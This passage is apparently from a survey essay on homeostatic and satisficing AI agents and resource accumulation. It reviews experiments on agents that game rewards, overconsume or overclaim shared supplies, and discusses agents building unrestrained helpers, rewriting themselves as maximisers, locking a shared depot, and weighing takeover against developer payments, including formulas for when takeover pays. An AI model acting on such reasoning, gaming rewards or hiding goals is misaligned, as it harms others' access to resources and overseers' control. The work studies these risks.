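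With slow-growing needs, the agents pressed the reset on 6% or 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. With faster-growing needs, they pressed it on 27% or 19% of steps. Their actions stayed close to random throughout. In the door task, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

The trained agents abandoned the task even though the cap on the reward had removed the incentive to do so. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the door task and found that on every one an agent could earn at least 1.46 points, after discounting, by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They collected almost all of the reward for satisfied needs but missed the larger reward for the task, so they had failed to learn how to maximise their reward.

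Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. Even an agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which is enough to keep its needs low. The agent therefore has little left to learn about meeting its needs, and the frequent small rewards for doing so may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this explanation. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at some point, but only 7 of the 77 that later failed had ever begun to learn how to reach it.

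A penalty of 0.1 points for each press of the reset restored the agents' performance on the task. They solved it in 20 of 20 runs with that penalty, compared with 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 points and 1 of 20 with no penalty. Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 with the larger penalty. Pressing at random would lose an agent about 9 points per episode with the larger penalty but less than 1 point with the smaller one, which may be why only the larger penalty pushed the agents out of their near-random behaviour.

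The runs without the reset include a direct test of γ. Some agents in the door task kept dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved a need, a behavior Metoyer calls farming. Before training, Metoyer calculated how much this loop would reduce deviation and predicted that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most 2 of 10 agents farming, but 7 of 10 farmed at either value.

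Whether agents farmed also depended heavily on how fast their needs grew, on normalisation, and on the task. With normalisation on, no agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Turning normalisation off at 1/40 stopped farming in all 60 runs, and no agent was still farming at the end of training in the corridor task. Among agents whose needs grew fastest, farming was a net loss, returning about −0.9 points on average, because it relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum.

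None of these agents stockpiled anything. They had nothing to store, and their needs returned to 0.5 at the start of every episode. The formulas for reserves assume an agent that responds correctly to γ, and these agents did not. An experimenter measuring accumulation therefore needs to work out the best policy separately, or they could mistake an effect of the learning algorithm for a preference for hoarding.

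### Agents that prefer a predictable world

Earlier experiments came closer to testing whether agents would control their surroundings. In 2021, Glen Berseth and colleagues published *SMiRL*, a method that rewards an agent for making observations similar to those it has already made. Such an agent is roughly homeostatic, and its set-point is whatever it is used to. Without any other reward, agents trained this way mostly learned to avoid or withstand disturbances. They learned to play Tetris, avoid fireballs in the video game *Doom*, keep a simulated human body from falling over and escape enemies in a maze.

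An agent with this reward could also make its observations predictable by staring at a wall. *Information Is Power*, which Nicholas Rhinehart and colleagues published the same year, addresses this by rewarding the agent for being certain about the state of the world, including the parts it can't currently see. One test world had an empty room and a room full of moving particles, which the agent could stop permanently by tagging them. The agents learned to seek out and stop the particles, although they could have waited in the empty room.

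As in the example of disabling the pump, the trained agents removed a disturbance they could have left alone. But the particles belonged to nobody, and stopping them had no drawback. The objective is also much broader than most homeostatic ones, because it gives an agent a reason to stop anything that moves unpredictably. The weather machine, by contrast, has no reason to interfere with a cloud that never covers its panel. Neither study tested whether agents would build a shelter or keep a reserve.

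### Food, drink and language models

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces small grid worlds to test the ideas behind *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*. Agents move around a five-by-five area containing food, water or other goods. Agents based on three standard learning algorithms trained for about a million steps, then faced 100 test episodes of 400 steps each in layouts they had not seen.

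When more food was always better, the best algorithm and a set of handwritten rules both scored 19.9 points. When the agent instead had to keep its food level within a range, the handwritten rules scored 8.2, and every trained agent scored between −90 and −93. An agent that moved at random scored −90.75. Pihlakas also tested the language model GPT-4o mini in one episode, after one practice episode. It matched the handwritten rules when more food was always better, but scored −92.75 when it had to keep its food level within a range.

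The scores suggest that at least some of these agents starved rather than overate. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 when it needed only food and −185.50, exactly twice as bad, when it needed both food and drink. Some of the trained agents got the same two scores when the layout was fixed. An agent that kept eating would have eaten too much and drunk too little, and the penalties for those two errors would probably not have matched so exactly. The agents with these scores more likely neither ate nor drank. The benchmark therefore shows that the agents failed to regulate themselves, but it is weak evidence of accumulation.

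Another world in the same set comes closer to showing overuse. Its food grows back more slowly when little is left, and new food can't appear elsewhere while the agent is eating. The random agent scored 9.0 there, while no trained agent scored above 4.7 in unfamiliar layouts. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find its first meal, which gives the food time to spread. But the handwritten rules scored only 0.6 because they didn't allow enough for regrowth, so a low score can also come from a lack of foresight.

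*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gives clearer evidence of runaway accumulation, in a test with no map. At each step, a language model receives its current levels and its whole history, then replies with an amount to consume. Each level has a target, and random changes push the level up or down. The model earns 1 point per unit consumed. If a level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit between the level and the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten runs of 100 steps each.

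With one level to regulate, both models mostly stayed near the target. With two, they often did well at first and then drove one of the levels far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level until it was 227 units above target. In another, its requests for the second level rose from 15 to 325, mostly in steps of five. By then the level was almost 11,000 units too high. The last request earned 325 points for consumption, but the overshoot lost about 110,000.

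Caution can't explain this accumulation. The supply was unlimited, so the model had no shortage to prepare for, and it added the surplus to the regulated quantity itself, where the penalty applied. A homeostatic agent that followed its objective would have kept any reserve elsewhere or built none.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report what share of runs ended this way. They describe failures as rare with one need and systematic with two, and they publish the logs so that readers can count for themselves. In an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern because models fail at different times and on different needs. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Pihlakas and colleagues add that some runs stayed sound to the end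 and that a model that starts to run away usually doesn't recover.

They offer several possible explanations: the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximising when unsure, or struggle to keep track of two goals at once. The steady increases of five units fit the first explanation well. So does GPT-4o mini's behaviour in another task, where it harvested too little of a resource that grows back, repeating a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units even when the resource was at its maximum of 20. A habit of repeating earlier answers could produce both failures, whereas a general tendency to accumulate would not produce the second.

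Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite problem in that task and harvested too much. The models also had to divide 10 units a step between two totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but some runs still failed. Both are small models from 2024, and newer models may fail much less often.

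### Scarcity and shared supplies

Language models sometimes ask for more than they need from a common supply. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents with different needs request portions of a shared resource. GPT-4.1 Mini's average overclaim ratio, a measure of how far claims exceed true need, was 0.64 without a cap and 0.02 with a cap that the agents could not see. The agents were instructed to serve total welfare, so selfish instructions did not cause the overclaiming. With a visible cap, the ratio was 0.07, and it fell to zero when the agents also received a norm of requesting only what they needed.

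A few agents may also have aimed for the cap when they could see it. When the agent's true need was below 30, 16 of 256 requests matched the visible cap exactly, against 2 of 256 when the cap was hidden. These comparisons can't show whether the agents were guarding against later shortages or were careless. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the risk of a shortage and see whether the overclaiming changed with it.

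An agent can also respond to scarcity by lowering its set-point. *[Social] Allostasis* (Khan, 2025) simulated groups of six agents that needed food and company. Some had a fixed energy set-point of 0.7. In others, a stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol lowered the set-point as conditions worsened, to a minimum of 0.5, and the set-point rose again as they improved. A static world always had four food items. In a seasonal world, the number fell gradually to one and recovered, and in an extreme world it jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps.

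Over 24 runs per condition, agents with shifting set-points lived about 13% longer than those with fixed ones, and agents that also became more resistant to stress after friendly contact lived about 29% longer. The differences grew as the food supply became more variable. Khan also found that agents with both features stayed closer to their set-points. That result is partly a matter of definition, since an agent can reduce its deviation by moving the set-point, so the longer lives are better evidence.

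These agents follow fixed rules and have nowhere to store food, so they can't show whether a shifting set-point would replace a reserve. But the simulation suggests that a bad season doesn't necessarily make an agent demand more. A designer could get the opposite result by letting the set-point rise before an expected shortage. The agent would then store energy in its own body.

Whether an agent leaves resources for others seems to depend on whether its objective counts their shortages. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, paired an agent that had access to food with a trapped partner that had none. At each step, the first agent could eat or pass food to the partner. If either went hungry for ten steps, the episode ended for both. Agents whose objective counted only their own energy rarely passed food, even when they could see that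 the partner was hungry. They learned to share when half of the partner's deviation from its target energy level counted as their own. Of these, the agents that could also see the partner's hunger were the best at passing food when the partner needed it.

In a similar situation in Pihlakas's grid worlds, two agents need the same food tile and only one can eat at a time. An agent gains points when it lets the other eat. In changing layouts, all the trained agents scored below −80, close to random, while GPT-4o mini scored 11 and the handwritten rules scored 42. The scores also count the agent's own hunger and movement, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent kept the food for itself.

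Grimbly and colleagues' experiment is still the most relevant one on sensor noise. It varied how accurately foraging agents could sense their own needs, but it measured survival rather than how much the agents accumulated. The agents also preferred to be as full as possible, planned only three steps ahead and had no store outside the body, so the accuracy of their sensing could not have changed the size of a reserve.

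### A proposed test

The following experiment is a proposal. No published study appears to vary the discount factor, shock rate, sensor noise and storage cost together, and none of the experiments above measures how large a reserve an agent chooses to keep.

The weather machine would serve as the agent, and each storm would remove 20 units of charge for a single step. It can fetch fuel, which lowers its score by 1 point per unit, and keep it in a tank until a storm comes. The machine minimises the discounted sum of its squared deviations and of everything it gives up for fuel. (A reward for each reduction in deviation would make brief storms matter too little.) The experimenter would vary four things:

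- the discount factor, at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99
- the chance of a storm in each step, at 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 5
- the typical error of the gauge, at 0, 1 and 4 units
- the storage cost per unit in each step, at 0, 0.1 and 1 point.

That makes 81 combinations. With 20 training runs for each, as in most of Metoyer's experiments, the total is 1,620 runs.

The best amount of fuel is easy to calculate when the gauge is accurate. With x units in the tank, one more unit saves about 2·(20 − x) points in each storm. The machine should add fuel until the average saving per step equals what it gives up to store a unit, replace it when a storm uses it, and fetch it in the first place. This gives

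x* = 20 − [h + λ + (1−γ)/γ] / (2λ)

or zero if the result is negative. Here h is the storage cost and λ the chance of a storm. With a storage cost of 0.1, the best stocks are as follows.

| γ | Storm in 1 of 100 steps | Storm in 1 of 20 steps | Storm in 1 of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| 0.99 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 19.2 |

The discount factor matters most when storms are rare. An experimenter who tested it only with a storm every five steps would see little difference between the patient and impatient machines. The effect of storage cost also depends on the other factors. At γ = 0.99 and one storm in 20 steps, raising the storage cost from 0 to 1 lowers the best stock from 19.4 to 9.4 units. With one storm in 100 steps, the same increase lowers it from 19 units to zero.

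No storm removes more than 20 units, so a machine with an accurate gauge and plenty of experience doesn't need a tank of 40 as a precaution. A few runs without storms would provide another check, since the best stock is then zero. Gauge errors should barely affect how much fuel the machine holds unless the tank can cover nearly the whole storm or the experimenter adds a hard floor, such as the radio that fails at low charge.

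The experimenter can't set a discount factor for a language model, but can state in the instructions how much later steps count or how many remain. Halfway through a run, the experimenter could also announce that there will be no more storms. A model that had been preparing for storms should then stop buying fuel, while one that was repeating its earlier actions would probably keep buying it.

A test of the effect on others would add a neighbour with the same needs that draws on the same fuel depot. Suppose the depot holds 30 units, the same storms hit both, and fetching and storing fuel carry no penalty. A machine that cares only about its own charge would take 20 units and leave 10. If the machine gives the neighbour's squared shortfall half the weight of its own, as Yoshida and Man did, it should take 16.7 units and leave 13.3.

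The experimenter could then let the machine lock the depot. When the depot holds 40 units, both tanks can be full, so a lock gains the machine nothing. When it holds 30, a machine whose objective covers only its own charge can use the lock to secure its 20 units before the neighbour arrives. If the machine locks the depot only when fuel is short, it is responding to scarcity, as expected from its objective. If it also locks the depot when there is enough for both, its training must be the cause.

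## Design choices that limit accumulation, and how each can fail

If a machine locks the depot or fills a far larger tank than it needs, its designer can make it gather less in several ways, most of which change a single number in the protection model. In that model, an agent with a 1 in 20 chance of losing 1 point at each step acquires 3.9 units of protection when γ is 0.99 and each unit takes 0.1 points.

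### A shorter view of the future

Heavier discounting gives less weight to the future losses that protection could prevent. At γ = 0.5, the agent buys no protection. A fixed horizon has a similar effect. An agent that counts only the next ten steps, without discounting, buys 1.6 units, and one that counts only the next two buys none.

The drawback is more frequent shocks. The agent with γ = 0.5 still suffers one every 20 steps, while the agent with γ = 0.99 suffers one every 1,000. An owner who needs a machine to keep a radio working through the winter would have little use for one that never prepares for a storm.

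Impatience also stops limiting accumulation when protection becomes easy to get. At 0.001 points per unit, the agent with γ = 0.5 buys 4.6 units, more than the patient agent bought at the original rate. Redwood Research warns that even if a designer succeeds in training a short-sighted agent, its preferences might be unstable while it is in use and could be replaced by longer-term ones that give it more reason to seek power.

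Another approach keeps γ unchanged and relies on the agent expecting its set-points to change, which Pihlakas thinks often makes distant planning counterproductive. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each step that the designer replaces the set-point, and the agent gives no weight to anything after that. A discount factor of 0.99 then works like one of 0.94, and the agent buys 2.1 units instead of 3.9. But most of this effect disappears if the agent expects to pursue the new set-point afterwards, because fuel is about as useful for holding a battery at 60 units as at 50. Uncertainty about future targets discourages preparations that suit only one target, but it does little to stop the agent gathering money, fuel or control over a power line, which are useful for nearly all of them.

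### Charging for effort, and the tireless helper

A penalty on effort or holdings makes each unit of protection less worthwhile. If the penalty is 1 point per unit instead of 0.1, the agent acquires 1.6 units and accepts a shock every 100 steps. The penalty has to be large enough to matter during training, as Metoyer's penalties for pressing the reset showed. If the stock earns interest, a penalty can also raise the level at which the agent stops accumulating.

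A more serious problem is that the agent may get another agent to do the work. In a comment under *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a lazy AI with 100 paperclips does this by running a copy of itself without the laziness. The commenter compares the AI to a person in debt who can't concentrate at a desk job and decides to take Adderall. They add that giving the AI other things to do doesn't help, because it can do them while the copy guards the paperclips.

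In the protection model, an agent can gain from building a helper such as the copy even if that takes effort, whereas the commenter describes the copy as a small benefit that takes none. An agent that loses 0.1 points per unit of its own work gives up 0.39 points for 3.9 units of protection and expects to lose another 0.1 points to the remaining shocks. A helper whose work doesn't count in the agent's score could prevent nearly all of this loss, so the agent gains if building the helper takes less effort than 4.9 units of protection. Making the penalty on effort ten times larger lowers that limit only to 2.6 units, because the penalty also applies to the agent's own work. Once the agent has its 3.9 units, the helper can save it only 0.1 points, so the agent gains only if building the helper takes less effort than one unit.

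Pihlakas noted that people also build strong optimisers out of laziness, but disputed the figure of zero. The main agent remains responsible, including legally, for whatever its helper does. A request for 100 paperclips also normally has some purpose. Somebody authorised will collect them, so the agent doesn't need to keep the number at 100 for ever.

The point about purpose is sound for tasks that end, but the weather machine's task doesn't. The point about responsibility is advice to the designer, not a prediction of what the lazy AI would do. If the helper's effort counts against the main agent at the same rate as its own, the main agent gains little or nothing by delegating. But that effort can be counted only if someone finds the helper. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a 10-point penalty just outweighs a gain of 0.49 points. If the chance is 1%, the penalty has to be about 50 points.

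Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection using the example of a lazy person who sees a chance to create a much harder-working servant. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the general point as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", and adds that a lazy AI might also remove its own laziness if it found a way that took little enough effort. Laziness also restrains an agent less as it becomes more capable, because the same effort achieves more. People who say they have no great ambitions, for instance, might still ask a reliable genie to wipe out malaria.

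If Anyone Builds It considers training laziness into an AI, using practice problems that penalise it for doing too much or for persisting with a problem that takes too much effort. It predicts that even a huge international project of this kind would produce only "a surface patch", which would not survive once developers pushed the AI hard enough to cure cancer. It also argues that companies would be unlikely to try, since persistent agents are more profitable. The commercial argument is plausible. The prediction about training rests on a reading of past research, and the book offers no experiment that tests it.

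### Does an agent that settles for enough want to become a maximiser?

Instead of penalizing effort, a designer could build a satisficer, an agent that can stop once its expected utility reaches a set level. Stuart Armstrong argued against relying on this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). If Armstrong's satisficer assigns a utility of 1 to each paperclip and its level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten.

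The argument compares two worlds, one containing an agent that maximises some utility U and one containing an agent that only satisfices it:

E[U, given a maximiser of U] ≥ E[U, given a satisficer of U]

The maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the maximiser's expected U can't be lower. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) If a satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its target and can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to get there.

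The inequality doesn't show that a satisficer which is already content would rewrite itself as a maximiser, but one of the readers supplied a case in which it must. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she can expect only 8.5 from the game. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and could expect 9, so rewriting herself is the only way to reach her level.

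Another reader objected that the trouble comes from keeping "enough" outside the utility function. The table shows how Sally's game works out when the utility function includes it.

| What Sally's score measures | If she stays as she is | If she becomes a paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | 8.5 | 9 |
| Number of paperclips, ignoring any above 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Squared gap from 9 (lower is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

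With a cap at 9 she gains nothing by changing, and with a homeostatic score she would refuse to change. Armstrong accepted this but replied that such an agent is already maximising a bounded utility, and by the end of the exchange the two disagreed only about words. The danger with a homeostatic agent is therefore that one with a comfortable threshold will create another that strictly minimises deviation, not that it will turn into something that wants endless paperclips. In the protection model, the threshold agent stops at 3.9 units even when protection is free, but a minimiser built to get it there would continue past that point.

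Armstrong also tried to design an agent that stays satisfied over time, but couldn't make it work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the required level, it can reach that level once and then blind itself or switch itself off. It then gets no new information, so its expected utility never drops.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, changes the goal from "at least" to "exactly". Its agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, so a plan expected to produce far more doesn't meet the goal. The project proves that the agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach, provided that its model of the world is correct. The crudest way of doing this could be disastrous, since an agent told to restore the pre-industrial temperature could toss a weighted coin between causing an ice age and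 causing a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm instead mixes less extreme actions at each step, some that would overshoot and some that would fall short. Many plans meet the target, so the designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much each one changes the environment.

A squared penalty already rules out the coin toss. A battery that is equally likely to hold 0 or 100 units averages 50, but its expected squared deviation from 50 is 2,500. SatisfIA also requires a decision rule written by hand, which excludes any system in which a single large neural network makes the decisions and leaves open how well the method would work at the scale of current models.

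### A set-point for the stock itself

The squared penalty stops the weather machine from overcharging its battery but not from filling the tank. An obvious remedy is to give the tank a set-point too.

In the storage example, next period's supply is equally likely to be 4 units above need or 4 below, and the machine can turn away a surplus. Let the designer add a penalty of w·(x − 2)², where x is the fuel in the tank before the swing and w is the weight on this new target. The machine then minimises

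½(4 − x)² + w·(x − 2)²

and the best stock is (4 + 4w)/(1 + 2w), or about 2.7 units with a weight of 1. The difference from a flat charge is much larger when the swings grow from 4 units to 40. The last column shows what the machine would give up, with those larger swings, for a key to the district depot that lets it take whatever it needs in a shortage.

| Rule for the tank | Best stock, swings of 4 | Best stock, swings of 40 | Value of the depot key, swings of 40 |
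|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Charge of 1 point per unit | 3 | 39 | 39.5 |
| Set-point of 2, weight of 1 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 481 |
| Set-point of 2, weight of 10 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 688 |

A heavily weighted set-point does what the designer wanted, but it leaves the machine about 36 units short in a bad period. A machine that can't store fuel also has far more to gain from the key, which the set-point doesn't cover because it isn't fuel in the tank. A contract for priority delivery or a hold over the person who runs the depot would be just as attractive. Limiting one form of security makes every form outside the limit more valuable, so a designer who counts only the visible stock may turn a hoarder into an agent that seeks control.

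The designer can also fail to count the agent's whole stock. Pihlakas describes a general error in which one large discrepancy is split into many small ones and the total goes unnoticed. Squared penalties are particularly prone to this. An excess of 20 units in one tank adds 400 points to the penalty, but the same excess spread evenly across ten tanks adds only 40. The penalty has to apply to the total of everything the agent can draw on, wherever it is.

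If a machine has a two-sided target of 2 units for its tank, it also has a reason to hold 2 units, and to stop anyone from taking them, even where storms never happen. Penalising only amounts above 2 avoids this.

To catch a case like the depot key, the designer could score the machine's effect on other people. Pihlakas suggests including goals such as low impact and human autonomy in the same squared formula, so that changes to the existing state would count as deviations. The machine would then lose points when the neighbour could no longer get fuel. Effect on other people is a better target than the size of the tank, but it is harder to measure. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking by power works for all distributions of goals also suggests that no single measure will cover every kind of control.

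### Several goals at once

Adding goals changes what an agent gives up for protection in another way, because time spent on the shelter is time it can't spend on its other goals. Pihlakas relies on this tradeoff for much of the argument that homeostatic agents are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a single goal that never satiates makes the whole set of goals insatiable. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Pihlakas's is mainly about how an agent divides the resources it has, while the reply is about whether it wants more.

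Suppose the weather machine aims to keep its battery at 50 units, with a squared penalty for any deviation, and also values scientific measurements at ln(1 + m), where m is the energy it spends on them. The measurement goal has the diminishing returns that Pihlakas recommends, but no ceiling. With 100 units of energy, the machine puts almost exactly 50 into the battery and 50 into measurements. With 1,000 units, it puts about 50 into the battery and 950 into measurements. Diminishing returns keep it from neglecting the battery, but it can always use more energy for measurements, so it still has a reason to gather more.

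Gathering stops when it harms something else that the agent cares about. Suppose each unit of energy the machine collects for measurements pushes a neighbour's supply 0.1 units off target, and the machine's objective includes the square of that gap. It then maximises

ln(1 + m) − (0.1m)²

which is highest at 6.6 units, even if the energy is free. Had the machine valued every measurement equally, it would have stopped at 50. Here the diminishing returns do help, but only because there is a growing penalty for them to run into.

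Pihlakas is right if gathering resources disturbs an agent's other goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right if it doesn't, which is what they expect of a very capable AI. People destroy chimpanzee habitat even though they already have plenty of land, because they can take more without giving up what they have. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI could likewise take Earth's resources without giving up those elsewhere. It would lose little by leaving people alone, but it would still need a reason to do so. A goal that covers the neighbour's supply would give it one, if training actually instils that goal.

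Giving an agent more goals can add risk. If each goal has an independent 5% chance of being insatiable by mistake, an agent with 20 goals has a 64% chance of having at least one insatiable goal. However, a reader of Armstrong's post argued that an agent with many goals would find it harder to wreck the things it doesn't care about, because they are connected to things it does care about. Armstrong answered that an agent that settles for enough of several things is still a satisficer, since the designer can combine its goals into one by scoring it on whichever goal is furthest behind. The agent could therefore still have a reason to turn itself into a maximiser of the combined score.

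Squared penalties can also fail when the agent can't reach a target. Suppose one quantity is 100 units off and an hour's work closes the gap by only 0.1, while another is 5 units off and an hour's work closes it by 1. An hour's work reduces the penalty by about 20 points for the first quantity and 9 for the second, so the agent keeps working on the first, even though it is nearly hopeless. Pihlakas calls such a goal a kind of negative utility monster and says the agent needs some form of triage, meaning it must be able to give up on a goal. Safety goals need a limit as well, or the agent might use all the resources in the universe to check that it has never done any harm.

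In everyday use, the main loss is time. An agent that tried to keep food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would run back and forth between them and end up short of both, so it has to tolerate temporary imbalance.

### Guaranteeing the supply

The measures so far reduce what an agent gains from reserves or increase what it gives up to get them. An owner can instead remove the need for reserves, for instance by promising to refuel the weather machine after every storm. In the protection model, the more the agent believes this promise, the lower the chance of a loss it expects. If each unit of protection takes 0.1 points, the agent acquires none when it is at least 98% sure that the owner will deliver, but still acquires 1.6 units when it is 90% sure. If each unit takes 0.001 points, even an agent that is 99% sure acquires 3.9 units.

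Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy AI systems' unintended wants when they are easy to satisfy works in a similar way. It compares such wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person as long as there is enough to eat. In its other example, a hungry dog works harder for treats as long as the trainer controls the food, but is less obedient than a fed dog when the trainer can't see it or a bag of food has spilled nearby. AI systems that do safety research too difficult for people to check are like the dog the trainer can't see.

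An AI that wants high scores is the clearest candidate for such treatment. A developer could satisfy it with very few resources by computing a training update with the maximum reward and never using the updated model. Some similar wants can't be satisfied this way, such as wanting rewards because they bring long-term power, or wanting to influence the version that developers actually deploy. Nor would this work for an agent that seeks reserves as insurance against its owner.

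To find out how much is enough, Redwood suggests an experiment with real payments.

1. Take a task like those the AI will do in practice, and fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, that it gets if the developers catch it undermining their control.
2. Choose a satiation level, such as 0.99.
3. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
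4. Adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent, and repeat with other tasks.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and its favourite cheap outcome is worth 1, then S is worth 0.99. The developers pay S for as long as the AI appears to cooperate. An AI with only cheap wants then gains from a takeover only if

chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep paying

With complete confidence the limit is 99%, and with even odds it is about 50%. Without any payment, any chance of success would do.

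This is the same kind of limit as in the weather machine's choice about seizing control, and it weakens in the same way when the agent wants something that only control can bring. Suppose that easily satisfied wants make up 90% of what an AI cares about, and the remaining 10% is an ambitious goal it can reach only by taking over. Cooperation is worth 0.891 to it and a successful takeover is worth 1, so it should still hold back unless its chance of success is above 89%. If the proportions are reversed, the limit is about 10%. Even in the first case, satisfying the easy wants leaves only the ambitious goal to guide what the AI does where the developers can't observe it. Redwood describes such an AI as, in effect, entirely ambitious, though still very averse to being caught, and compares it to well-fed citizens who oppose their government and now have time to organise. The test doesn't protect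 against a goal that the AI chooses to hide.

Deals can also fail because the AI doesn't believe it will be paid. Potham (2026) points out in *Making Credible Deals With AI* that a lab controls an AI's training data, the results its tools return and everything else it sees while it works. The lab could therefore fake the website of a foundation that promises to honour deals, or forge a signed contract. Potham proposes mechanisms such as holding the payment in escrow, but is unsure how well they would resist tampering. Redwood recommends that developers pay what they promise even during the experiments, so that an AI has a record by which to judge them, although it may doubt that record too.

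The test is hard to run. When Redwood tried a simple version on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two samples it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it chose nothing. The method also works only for wants that arise separately in each task. A developer can't honestly experiment with a model's wish to be stored permanently, because the developer either stores it or doesn't. And an AI that weighs a stated 99% chance sensibly may still be overconfident about its own plans and attempt a takeover that, according to the formula, it should avoid.

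Giving an AI the high score it wants may make it less useful. If it kept working after its code had failed the tests ten times because it wanted that score, it might give up sooner once satisfied. Further training could restore the effort, but it might also teach the AI to be dissatisfied with any reward that is easy to provide, which would undo the measure. Redwood also thinks the AI's work might improve, because an AI that already has the score it wants has less reason to cheat on tasks that nobody can check. Developers can measure the effect on usefulness before they adopt the policy.

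The limit on takeover also depends on the AI having a real chance of failing. For systems vastly more powerful than humanity, Redwood expects a high risk of takeover even if their unintended wants are easy to satisfy. An AI with more than a 99% chance of success would gain by taking over to get the last 1% of satisfaction, however reliably the developers provide the rest.
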